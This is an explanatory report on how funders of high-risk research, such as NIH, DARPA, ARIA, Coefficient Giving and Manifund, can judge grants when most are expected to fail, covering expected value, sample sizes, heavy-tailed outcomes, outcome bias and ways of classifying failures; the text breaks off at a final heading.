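# How funders judge long-shot research when most bets should fail

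## What a funder of long shots wants to know

In hits-based giving, a funder of research or other projects accepts many failures in exchange for a chance at a few very large successes. Several government research agencies and some philanthropies work this way. People usually compare it to venture capital, where a few enormous successes bring in most of the value and investors write off much of the rest.

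Venture capitalists eventually learn from their financial returns how well they chose, but research funders mostly get reports. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large American philanthropic organisation, concedes that philanthropy has poor feedback loops: a company that never turns a profit eventually shuts down, but no similar mechanism moves money from donors who choose badly to donors who choose well. A funder of long shots therefore needs another way to learn whether its choices are good while most of its projects are failing, as it predicted.

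### Expected value

The case for long shots rests on expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a statement of the organisation's approach, compares two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The other would prevent 5,000 if it worked, but it has only a 10% chance of working and would otherwise achieve nothing. The expected value of the risky grant is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, the same as the safe one, so Coefficient Giving would see the two as equally promising.

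A funder who cares only about expected value doesn't favor risk for its own sake. Such a funder would choose the risky grant only if its payoff or its chance of success were higher. With a 12% chance of success, it would prevent 600 deaths in expectation, more than the safe grant.

In real cases, somebody has to guess the 10%. If the true chance was 5%, the risky grant would prevent only 250 deaths on average, and the funder should have turned it down. But in either case, the funder will most likely see no benefit afterwards, whether or not the guess was right. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and it points out that failed bets have real costs. It treats both as practical reasons to lean towards safer grants, even when the theoretical calculation favours the risky one.

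Funders use the terms "portfolio" and "hit" loosely. In this report, a portfolio is all the grants a funder makes under one strategy, judged together. A hit is a grant whose benefit is many times that of a typical grant in the same portfolio, so a project can succeed without being a hit. Coefficient Giving expects some of its grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as it forecast, and a few to produce a disproportionate share of the benefit. These expectations are less extreme than the 90% failure rate in its example.

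An output is what a grantee produces, such as a paper, a tool or a trained researcher. An outcome is the change in the world the output was meant to bring about. Coefficient Giving has paid for work on gene drives, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population, in the hope of stopping mosquitoes from carrying malaria. Coefficient Giving says the money has advanced the science, which is an output, but has not yet saved lives, which is the intended outcome.

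### The funders

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main funder of medical research, and the cautious institution that people usually compare with risk-taking funders. As of fiscal 2023, nearly 82% of its budget went to outside research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). It made over 64,000 grants a year in fiscal 2023 and 2024, before the policy changes that the service describes in *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026).

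Panel members give each proposal for an R01, the main NIH grant for university scientists, one score for its overall impact. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, argue that a single score lets worries about feasibility outweigh a small chance of an important finding. They recall a saying from when one NIH institute was judging proposals on protein structure: "No crystal, no grant." Their remedy is again expected value. Reviewers would first state how valuable a finding would be, then how probable it is, and a formula would combine the two. They say nobody had yet tried this in peer review.

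The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a private American funder of biomedical science. It employs established scientists for seven-year terms while they keep their laboratories at their home institutions. The terms can be renewed indefinitely after a review. Harvard Medical School puts the support at roughly $11 million per scientist over the seven years.

The United States created the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) out of alarm at Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. DARPA relies on program directors, whom it calls "program managers", to choose projects and steer them, and they can also end them. The agency concentrates on research that shows a technology can work. Outside partners then take over and put the technology into use, a handover known as transition. DARPA's budget for fiscal 2026 was $4.322 billion.

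ARPA-E applies the same model to energy. Its parent, the Department of Energy, says it funds technologies too early for private investment, and ARPA-E (2024) reports providing $3.68 billion to over 1,500 projects since 2009. Its program directors serve renewable three-year terms. They can depart from reviewers' scores when recommending projects, and according to a 2017 National Academies review, they must recommend ending projects that fall short.

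The United Kingdom's version is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropists can take risks that governments can't, because governments have to justify their decisions to voters. Parliament tried to avoid this constraint through legislation. Section 3 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets ARIA give particular weight to research that could bring significant benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". Section 8 stops ministers from dissolving the agency until ten years after the Act passed. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists 15 programmes, more than 200 research teams and over £500 million in commitments.

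The remaining three are philanthropic. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who had given away over $4 billion with its help by then. It has funded work on AI safety since 2015. On its forum account, it reports directing over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that about $400 million of this went to AI safety.

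The Long-Term Future Fund is far smaller. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. In mid-2026 it was in transition, and its funding might be delayed.

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, specialises in regranting, which means giving individual experts a budget each to make grants on a donor's behalf. Thirteen of these regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

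All three support alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For example, Manifund has funded Apollo Research, which builds tests for scheming (when an AI system covertly pursues its own aims), and Neuronpedia, which makes open-source tools for studying what goes on inside AI models. "AI safety" also includes policy work and protection against misuse, and funders' published totals usually cover this wider field.

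### Four questions

Someone who asks whether a grant "worked" could be asking any of these:

1. Did the project work?
2. Did the grant cause it to work?
3. Was the decision to fund it sound?
4. Is the whole portfolio worth what it cost?

One of Manifund's grants shows how the answers can differ. In August 2023 four of its regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus grew, merged with an organisation called Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety grant that funder had ever made. Manifund treats its $143,000 as if it were an early stake in a company. That stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in its whole history.

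Timaeus grew, and a well-informed funder thinks highly of it, but that doesn't establish that it worked. A large grant reflects another funder's opinion about future research. It is not an output of Timaeus's research or an outcome, which in this field would be AI systems that behave as people intend.

Whether the grant caused the growth depends on what would have happened without it. Manifund gave Timaeus its first money, so its claim to credit is fairly strong, though another donor might have turned up a few months later. The claim is weaker for Apollo Research, which had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and another funder when Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000 in the second half of 2023. Manifund itself calls this success less exciting for that reason.

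Whether the four regrantors made a sound decision depends on what they could know in August 2023, not on what happened to Timaeus in 2026. To judge their choice, one would want to know their reasons at the time and have some idea of what else they could have done with the money.

Manifund writes of its portfolio that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". This can be right, even though the successes are picked out afterwards. If one hit was worth more than the entire programme cost, the programme has paid for itself whatever happened to the other grants, so long as they did no serious harm. But the calculation needs an accurate value for the hit and a fair estimate of the programme's share of the credit, and I would not infer either from the size of someone else's cheque. Even a correct calculation covers only the past, and the hit may have been luck. A donor deciding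 whether to give next year wants to know whether the regrantors are good at choosing grants.

In its first call for proposals, in 2009, ARPA-E said its success as an organisation would depend on whether its portfolio contained the most promising options for transforming energy and how well it managed them. It added that the nation would ultimately judge it on whether those technologies were used widely enough to cut oil consumption and greenhouse gas emissions. Outsiders can inspect a portfolio within a few years, but a fall in national oil use takes much longer to show and has many causes besides ARPA-E.

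ARIA is early in the same wait. It says it measures success by the lives, industries and communities that its work transforms. After three years, it can report mostly its own activity and some early outputs, such as funding calls for eight new programmes against a target of seven, and a field-ready battery prototype that an Arctic observation team produced in three months. Nobody should expect an agency this young to have transformed an industry, but a poor portfolio could have produced similar results by now, just as a good one could.

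### A defence and an excuse

Suppose two funders each report that nine in ten of their grants failed. One chose carefully among projects with very large possible benefits and had ordinary luck. The other has poor judgement, or has been giving money to friends. Both can truthfully say "we expected most to fail", which is a reasonable defence of the first funder's grants but also lets the second excuse bad choices.

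The promises that funders make in advance do little to separate the two. In *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible*, ARIA writes of the people it backs that "many will fail to meet their target", while those who succeed will bring massive social and economic returns. Both a single failed project and a run of them are consistent with that promise. There is also no agreed failure rate against which to judge funders. Adam Russell, an anthropologist who worked at DARPA and was the first, temporary head of its health counterpart, ARPA-H, reports an unofficial consensus that somewhere between 5% and 30% of such agencies' programs should succeed. An agency could have anywhere from 14 to 19 failures in 20 programs and still fall within that range.

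Russell's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (2023), distinguishes a technical failure, where the idea turns out not to work, from a mistake by the people who funded it. Too few technical failures may even be evidence that funders made the mistake of playing safe, so a low failure rate is no more reassuring by itself than a high one. Russell wants agencies to estimate the risk of each project and then track how many fail. He also sees why they hold back, since records of failure invite criticism and "an agency can't be attacked for what it isn't set up to know".

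Coefficient Giving doesn't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. With a goal on record, people can at least agree later that a project missed it. The organisation is also fairly open about its misses. After COVID-19, for example, it supported advocacy for stronger pandemic preparedness, and most of the public spending the advocates wanted was never authorised. But a clear goal only shows whether a project worked, so the advocacy may have been either an excellent bet that lost or a poor one.

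Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, was sympathetic to the approach but worried that poor selection could turn it into "random giving", which would be worse than making a few poor bets. Even in a field where the top 1% of projects are superb, a funder who can't identify them might end up with average ones, which might do less good than a well-tested charity. Stories of famous hits would not reveal this problem, because they leave out the funders who never had one.

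Wildeford thought history could settle the matter. He proposed estimating the good done by the biggest hits of the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000, and dividing it by all the money those foundations spent over those 25 years. If the result was about as good as giving cash to poor people, he would be convinced. He offered $1,500 for a satisfactory answer, later raised the sum to $2,000, and found a volunteer. In August 2017 he reported that the project was not feasible in that form. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and those that did typically had none from before 2000.

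## Why counting successes says little

Even complete records might not have settled Wildeford's question for any single funder. Hits are rare, and most funders make too few grants for the number of hits to be good evidence of how well they choose.

### Twenty grants

Suppose a funder's true hit rate is 10%, meaning that each grant has a 10% chance of becoming a hit, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that 20 grants include no hits is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For a funder with a true hit rate of 5%, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

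| Hits among 20 grants | Chance if the true rate is 10% | Chance if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 36% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% |
| 2 | 29% | 19% |
| 3 or more | 32% | 8% |

A run of 20 grants without a hit is still some evidence of the lower success rate. A donor who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 75%. With one hit in 20 grants, that probability would be only 58%. If two funders with these rates made 20 grants each, the worse funder would get at least as many hits as the better one about 39% of the time.

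To work out how many grants would be enough, the donor has to decide how often it is acceptable to be wrong. Say the donor wants to know whether a funder's hit rate is above 5%. The donor accepts a 5% chance that a funder whose rate is really 5% will pass by luck (a one-sided 5% test), and wants an 80% chance of recognising a funder whose rate is really 10% (80% power). With the normal approximation, which treats the number of hits as if it followed a bell curve, the number of grants is:

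n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 150

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single grant at each rate, and the denominator is the gap between the rates. A smaller gap takes many more grants to detect. Recognising a funder with a true rate of 7.5% would take about 540 grants. If the donor wants to compare two funders and knows neither rate in advance, telling 5% from 10% takes about 340 grants from each.

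Few programmes for long shots are close to this size. The NIH Director's Pioneer Award, one of four NIH awards meant for high-risk research, goes to about seven scientists a year, according to Stephan and Franzoni. At that pace it would take about 21 years to make 150 awards, and longer to see what came of the last ones. By then the staff, the reviewers and the science would all have changed, so it would be odd to assign one "true hit rate" to the whole period. ARPA-E, with over 1,500 projects, has enough for a count of successes to be useful, but its program directors do much of the choosing, and each director has far fewer projects.

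### When one grant outweighs the rest

Counting also treats all hits as equal. Suppose that 90 of 100 grants produce no benefit, nine produce 10 units of benefit each and one produces 1,000. The total is 1,090 units, and the one large hit accounts for 92% of it. The average is 10.9 units per grant, but without that hit it would be about 0.9. Results like these are heavy-tailed, which means that a few extreme cases make up most of the total.

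Suppose an evaluator picks 20 of the 100 grants at random to study closely. There is a 20% chance that the large hit is among them. If it is, the sample's average will be at least 50, almost five times the true average. The other 80% of the time, the sample's average will be at most 4.5, far below the true one, even if the sample includes all nine of the grants worth 10.

A cautious funder whose 100 grants were each worth 5 would have a perfect success rate but produce less than half the total benefit of the long-shot funder. In four samples out of five, the evaluator would still rank the cautious funder first.

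Studying all 100 grants solves only part of this problem, because the same strategy could have produced different results by chance. If every grant had a 1% chance of being worth 1,000, there was a 37% chance that none of the 100 would be.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common where people have measured returns. *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding* (Buzzacchi, 2022) cites work by Scherer and Harhoff on patents, start-ups and new drugs. In every dataset they studied, the top 10% of cases brought in more than 48% of the revenue, and often more than 80%. This is private revenue, so it is only indirect evidence about the public benefits of research, which nobody has measured in the same way.

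Scherer and Harhoff also simulated what happens as an investor backs more projects, and found that it depends on the exact shape of the tail. With a log-normal distribution, the average result settles down as the portfolio grows, but with some Pareto–Lévy distributions it never does, because a larger sample is more likely to include an enormous result that shifts the average again. Buzzacchi adds that good proposals are in limited supply, so a funder who makes more grants in the hope of finding a big success will have to accept weaker ones.

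### Very high and very low success rates

Suppose a funder can choose between a project with a 90% chance of being worth 10 and one with a 5% chance of being worth 1,000. The expected values are 9 and 50. A funder who always chose the first kind would succeed 90% of the time but give up more than four-fifths of the expected benefit. So Russell is right that very few failures can be a sign of playing safe, though the funder may instead have unusually good judgement or a generous definition of success.

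There is evidence that funders lean towards caution, including those who say they want risk. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews studies of several funders. The European Research Council exists to support high-risk, high-gain science, but applicants who had already published highly novel work were less likely to win its grants. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score. The average funding rate was 21.4%. At NIH, R01 grants whose early results reflected more risk-taking had renewal rates between 4% and 9.5% lower.

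A cautious funder may also receive fewer bold proposals, because scientists can learn from its decisions. Young applicants whom the European Research Council turned down, but who could still apply again, went on to publish less novel work than those who won.

A low success rate isn't proof of boldness either. Buzzacchi compares a project with a 25% chance of returning 1 to one with a 10% chance of returning 2. The second looks bolder because it fails more often and offers a bigger prize, but its expected return is 0.20, against 0.25 for the first. A funder who cares about expected value should turn it down.

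This may surprise people used to financial markets, where higher risk usually comes with a higher expected return. Buzzacchi explains that if a security is risky and pays badly, nobody wants it, so its price falls until the return is high enough to attract buyers. Research proposals have no such price. Some are unlikely to work and wouldn't matter much if they did, and a funder who picks many of those will have plenty of failures.

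### Bets that fail together

The calculations so far assume that grants succeed or fail independently, but research projects often share methods, build on the same earlier findings or use the same facilities. Suppose all 20 of a funder's grants rely on one scientific assumption, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each grant has a 20% chance of becoming a hit, and if it is wrong, none of them can. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, as before, but the chance of seeing no hits in 20 grants is now 51% instead of 12%.

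One way to express the loss is the effective number of grants, the number of independent grants that would give as much information about the hit rate. If every pair of grants has the same correlation ρ, then n grants are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In this example ρ is about 0.11, so the 20 grants are equivalent to between six and seven. Making more grants of the same kind doesn't help much, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 9 here. Even with 1,000 grants that all relied on the same assumption, the share of hits would be no more reliable than the share among nine independent grants.

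Correlation between projects usually makes no difference to a portfolio's expected value, so a funder who cares only about expected value can often ignore it when choosing grants. The exception is when several projects have the same goal and reaching it once is enough. Two projects with a 10% chance each have a 19% chance of producing at least one success if they are independent, but only a 10% chance if they always succeed or fail together. Backing different methods therefore improves the chance of reaching the goal.

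Buzzacchi gives an example of three projects with the same goal. A and B use similar methods that the experts like, while C uses a different method that they rate lower. The expected returns are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.70, so a panel that scored each proposal separately and could fund two would pick A and B. But the results of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, while those of B and C are uncorrelated. Choosing B and C instead lowers the average return from 0.975 to 0.825, but it also lowers the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results vary, from 0.27 to 0.17. A risk-averse funder might well accept that trade.

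It matters less which funder makes which grant. As Buzzacchi notes, the public gets the same protection whether one agency backs both B and C or two agencies back one each. A small funder that puts everything into one approach may be acting quite sensibly if others are backing the alternatives, but its own record will be very hard to interpret.

Diversification also helps less with long shots than with ordinary investments. In a portfolio of shares, one company's good year can offset another's bad one. When most projects return nothing and a few return a great deal, no moderate gains and losses cancel out, so the funder must rely mostly on making many grants.

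### Unusual research and the spread of results

Since hits are rare, an evaluator might look at the whole spread of results instead. If a funder is taking risks, its projects should produce more very good and more very poor results than a cautious funder's. An evaluator can measure this with citations to ordinary papers, without waiting for a breakthrough.

Unusual research seems to have more variable results. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) used 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical papers to map which chemicals scientists had studied together, then sorted projects into three kinds. A "repeat" project contained only relationships between chemicals already in the literature, a "new" project had at least one new relationship between known chemicals, and a "jump" brought in a chemical that had not appeared before. Papers from repeat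 projects averaged 8.38 citations, those from new projects 11.00 and those from jumps 12.90. Citations to the rarer kinds of work also varied more.

These averages make risky projects look better than they are, because projects that never led to a paper aren't in the data. Foster and colleagues therefore asked how often a risky project would have to succeed to be worthwhile for a scientist who wanted only citations. Dividing 8.38 by 11.00 gives 0.76, so a new project would have to be at least 76% as likely to lead to a paper as a repeat project. For a jump, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues thought risky projects probably succeed less often than that, and concluded that the extra citations don't make up for the risk. They had no data on the failures, so their conclusion rests on a guess, though a reasonable one.

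Other measures of novelty give broadly similar results. Franzoni and Veugelers describe work by Wang and colleagues on papers that cite combinations of journals nobody had cited together before. These papers get more citations on average, and are more likely than other papers to become highly cited, but also more likely to get few citations or none. Those that become highly cited take longer to do so. Uzzi and colleagues, however, found that the most cited papers are largely conventional and contain only a few unusual combinations, so maximizing novelty is evidently not the best strategy.

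It may matter whether work is new to the world or only to the person doing it. Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the further researchers move from their own earlier work, the less impact the new work has. They call this the pivot penalty, and it seems to have grown over time. An anonymous reviewer of the working paper objected that it under-explored the benefits of pivoting and that the timing of rewards might explain some of the result (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025).

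*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that students who changed discipline on entering a PhD finished the degree less often than others, and their publications and citations were no more likely to be outstanding. A funder of long shots would accept a lower average if pivoting also produced more exceptional results, but among these students it apparently didn't.

Machine learning is a counterexample. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that researchers who moved away from their earlier work after 2013, when deep learning was taking off, published less but had more impact. The difference in impact was close to zero until 2015 and then grew, which fits the reviewer's point about timing. But these researchers moved at the start of an enormous boom, which a funder can't count on.

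### Austria's 1000 Ideas programme

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) set up its 1000 Ideas programme in 2019 for radical ideas at an early stage, and tells applicants that it wants "courage to fail". Grants average around €150,000 and last up to two years. Reviewers don't see the applicants' names. Members of the fund's board screen the proposals, and an international jury then recommends some for immediate funding and marks others as worthy of funding. The board draws a similar number of winners from this second group by lot, which can also help a funder test its own judgement. Over five calls, the programme funded 107 of 1,135 applications.

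*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compares the program with the fund's ordinary grants to principal investigators. It adjusts citations for field and year, then uses a statistical model to remove each researcher's usual citation level and each group's average trend. It then measures how much the remainder varied in the years after the funding decision.

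| Applicants | Standard deviation, ordinary grants | Standard deviation, 1000 Ideas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 2.454 | 3.009 | below 0.001 |
| Unfunded | 2.521 | 2.969 | 0.300 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups varied equally. It is tiny for the funded researchers and unremarkable for the unfunded ones. Vingre and colleagues infer that the two programmes attract applicants with a similar spread, and that the wider spread comes from the conditions of 1000 Ideas funding. Vingre argues in *Funding high-risk research* that spread is worth measuring because a programme for risky research should produce a broader range of results, including failures and exceptional successes, and not simply a better average.

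The figures for unfunded applicants weaken that inference. The gap between the programmes is 0.56 among funded researchers and 0.45 among unfunded ones, so roughly four-fifths of it is present without any grant. Within 1000 Ideas, the standard deviation was 3.009 for funded researchers and 2.969 for unfunded ones, a difference that is statistically significant (p = 0.024) but only about 1%. A simpler explanation for most of the gap is that 1000 Ideas attracts people whose citations vary more anyway. FWF may be happy with that, but it would mean the spread depends more on who applies than on what the grants did.

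The citations also cover everything a researcher published in a given year, not only papers from the grant. Applicants must already have at least a half-time research post paid for by other means, so much of what they publish may be unrelated to their risky idea. Only the first three calls, which led to 66 grants, were old enough to have three full years of results.

The evaluators also asked grantees about failure, meaning that the original approach or hypothesis had not worked out. Of those surveyed, 21% said this had happened, 34% said it had not, and 45% said their project was still running. Excluding projects still running, the failure rate is 38%. The evaluation discusses these answers under the heading "Failure as a sign of program success". Some of the failures did lead to new methods or better proposals. But if both failures and successes count in the programme's favour, it is hard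 to see what result could count against it.

A wide spread in grant outcomes has the same weakness, because a funder can produce it by choosing badly. Suppose a funder's 100 grants are all worth 10. A new director stops reading proposals carefully, and half of the next 100 grants turn out to be worthless, while the rest are still worth 10. The average falls from 10 to 5, and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 5. Anyone judging by spread alone would call the new director bolder.

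Carelessness of this kind should lower the average, but 1000 Ideas shows no sign of that. After the award, the funded researchers' citation impact rose by an estimated 0.60 relative to that of researchers on ordinary FWF grants, with a standard error of 0.38. The true change could plausibly be anything from a small fall to a large rise, so a collapse in quality is unlikely. Even a modest fall would have been hard to interpret, because novel work is slow to attract citations.

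The better test is whether the programme has produced more exceptional results than a cautious one would have with the same money. One board member told the evaluators that they fund projects despite the risk because the payoff is big, and a careless funder wouldn't get those big payoffs. Unfortunately, this test brings back the problem of small numbers. If each of those first 66 grants had a 1% chance of a very large success, there would be a 52% chance that none of them had one.

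## Telling a bad decision from bad luck

A funder that has made too few grants to judge by its success rate can still ask whether each grant was a sensible choice. Decision quality is how good a choice was, given what the funder could have known at the time. This includes anything it could have found out but didn't, so a funder that never called an applicant's referees can't excuse a bad choice by saying it didn't know what they would have said.

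The result plays no part in the definition, so good and bad decisions can each turn out well or badly. Take again the choice between certainly preventing 500 deaths and a long shot at preventing 5,000. If the long shot has a 12% chance it is the better grant, and if it has a 5% chance it is the worse one. Suppose funders choose the long shot 100 times in each situation, and the results match the odds exactly:

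| Decision | Grants that succeed | Grants that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good (12% chance of success) | 12 | 88 |
| Bad (5% chance of success) | 5 | 95 |

Nearly half of the 183 failures come from good decisions, and 5 of the 17 successes come from bad ones. Anyone who praised every success and blamed every failure would misjudge 93 of the 200 grants.

### Outcome bias

People judge decisions by their outcomes even when they know everything the decision maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) provided the classic evidence in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, which reports five experiments with students.

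In Baron and Hershey's first study, 20 students read about medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each one from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to operate, and the students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, the gap averaged 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven still rated decisions higher when the results were good.

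The students may have suspected that a doctor knew more than they did, so another experiment used simple gambles, such as a choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated the man who gambled 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the man who took the certain option 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. People may therefore also blame a funder for sensibly turning down a project that later succeeds elsewhere.

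The experiment closest to a donor's position asked 111 students whether they would let another student choose gambles for both of them. Each gamble was a draw from one of two decks, and a red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck was short of red, but not after a red one. The student who lost both draws had therefore decided better than the student who won both. Yet after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to hand over the choice and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

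Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Only 44 participants thought that results shouldn't count, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. None of the participants were professional grantmakers, but experience may not help much. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was too narrow to be informative.

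The bias may also affect how people work before they know the result. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people try harder to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that people judge their options in advance by the outcome they expect. For a given prize, raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% is worth as much as raising it from 90% to 95%. If grantmakers are like other people, they will put less effort into the first, even though funding long shots is mostly a matter of improving low chances.

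### How much one result should count

Baron and Hershey think results are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. Their participants knew the odds, but an outsider judging a funder rarely knows what the funder knew, so the result is a legitimate clue to the quality of the decision. It deserves even more weight when the decision maker has a motive to mislead. But people give it too much weight, and a simple calculation shows how little one failed long shot should count.

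Suppose that 10% of a good grantmaker's grants become hits, and 2% of a poor one's. A donor thinks a particular grantmaker is equally likely to be either. Bayes' rule tells the donor to multiply the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that each type would produce the observed result. A poor grantmaker fails 98% of the time and a good one 90%, so after n failures:

odds that the grantmaker is poor = (0.98 ÷ 0.90)ⁿ

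After one failure, the odds that the grantmaker is bad are 1.09 to 1, a probability of 52%, so the donor has learned almost nothing. It takes about 13 failures in a row to reach odds of 3 to 1, and a good grantmaker would start with such a run about a quarter of the time.

A hit is much stronger evidence than a failure, because a good grantmaker is five times as likely as a bad one to produce a hit. One hit raises the probability that the grantmaker is good from 50% to 83%, and it takes 19 failures to bring that probability back to 50%.

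All of this depends on assumptions that a real donor can't take for granted. There are only two types of grantmaker, the donor knows both hit rates, the rates never change, and each grant succeeds or fails independently of the others. Modest changes make a large difference:

- If a poor grantmaker's hit rate is 5% and not 2%, one hit raises the probability of "good" only to 67%, and odds of 3 to 1 the other way take 21 failures.
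- If only one grantmaker in five is good to begin with, one hit brings the probability to 56%.
- If the donor mistakes one failure in 20 for a hit, an apparent hit brings it to 68%.

The last change is probably the most realistic. Someone has to decide what counts as a hit, often years before the benefit is clear, and funders have a strong incentive to judge generously.

The calculation also treats all failures as alike, which ignores most of what a reviewer could learn from them. Suppose a laboratory project collapsed because nobody had checked whether the applicant could use the necessary equipment, and that an oversight like this is involved in 30% of a poor grantmaker's failures but only 5% of a good one's. The odds after one such failure are (0.98 × 0.30) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05), or about 6.5 to 1 that the grantmaker is poor. These percentages are guesses, but they show that a reviewer can learn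 more from one failure with a known cause than from a dozen that nobody looked into.

### Five kinds of failure

A reviewer with the grant file can sort failures by what they teach. The kinds below can overlap, and each comes with a test.

| What happened | Test |
|---|---|
| The project tested the idea and proved it wrong | Is there a result that would have come out differently if the idea had been right? |
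| The grantee did the work badly | Did the grantee miss or botch a step that was under its control and that a competent team would have managed? |
| Nobody tested the idea | Find the step in the plan where the idea would have faced its first real test. Did the project end before reaching it? |
| Events overtook the project | Is there a dated outside event that would have sunk even a well-run project? |
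| The project did harm | Is anyone worse off than they would have been without the grant? |

Funders of long shots should mind a failure least when the project properly tested its idea and proved it wrong, especially if the grantee publishes the result. It's easy to confuse this with a failure that left the idea untested, such as when a key researcher leaves halfway through or the work is so poor that the results mean nothing. The idea is then about as promising as it was before, and a funder who records it as disproved may later turn away a better team.

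Harm should be treated separately because the usual defence of long shots doesn't cover it. That defence rests on expected-value calculations in which a failed grant achieves nothing, so the most a funder can lose is the money. A project that hurts people can do far more damage than that, even if it meets all its goals. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, advised its staff to consider how much damage a project could do if it were misguided, and to search harder for counterarguments when the potential damage was greater. A reviewer can check whether staff followed this advice.

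After sorting a failure, the reviewer still has to judge whether the decision was bad by asking whether there were warning signs at the time. The funder was unlucky if a grantee with an excellent record did sloppy work, but not if two referees had warned that the applicant never finished anything. An outside event may have come without warning, or the same thing may have happened to the previous project.

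The same question applies to proposals that a funder rejected. According to Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* (2023), American science officials face consequences only for funding grants that look foolish, never for turning away great work. The paper recommends that NIH have independent scholars list the notable projects it rejected and compare them with similar applications from the same period. The scholars would then look for signs that reviewers could have spotted, or conclude that the rejections were bad luck.

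The comparison is essential because a list of missed hits alone invites outcome bias. In 1980, NIH reviewers firmly opposed Mario Capecchi's plan to work on gene targeting, which later won him a Nobel Prize. He did the work anyway, and the response to his 1984 application included the comment "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." But the advice may have been reasonable in 1980. We can't tell without knowing what became of the other proposals that looked equally unlikely.

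### Updates, lessons and impact

Open Philanthropy began by assuming that it would review each grant in depth and publish what it found. By 2018 it had changed its mind. In Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We’re Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, the explanation is that many long shots fail without any flaw in the funder's thinking or the grantee's work, so tracking each one closely "isn't very informative". Staff would instead talk to grantees informally by phone about every six months and report three things internally:

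- An update is news that raises or lowers the impact they expect from the grant, compared with what they expected when they made it.
- A lesson is a change in how they think about giving, either in one programme or in general.
- Impact is a major milestone that they are reasonably confident has made the world better or worse. A published paper or a new hire doesn't qualify.

When a grant with a 50% chance of working fails, that is a negative update, but it doesn't necessarily offer a lesson that should change anyone's view of how to give. Davis expected most grants to yield no lessons. Many yielded no major updates either, particularly in advocacy and field-building, where grantees seldom clearly succeed or clearly fail. When a grant came up for renewal, staff returned to the questions they had raised at the start and scored their own predictions.

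The Bayesian example supports half of this policy. Close tracking isn't worth much if it reveals only that another long shot has failed. But it can also reveal why the project failed, and a funder who phones twice a year could easily miss an oversight that the grantee doesn't know about or would rather not mention.

### The Haitian farm workers

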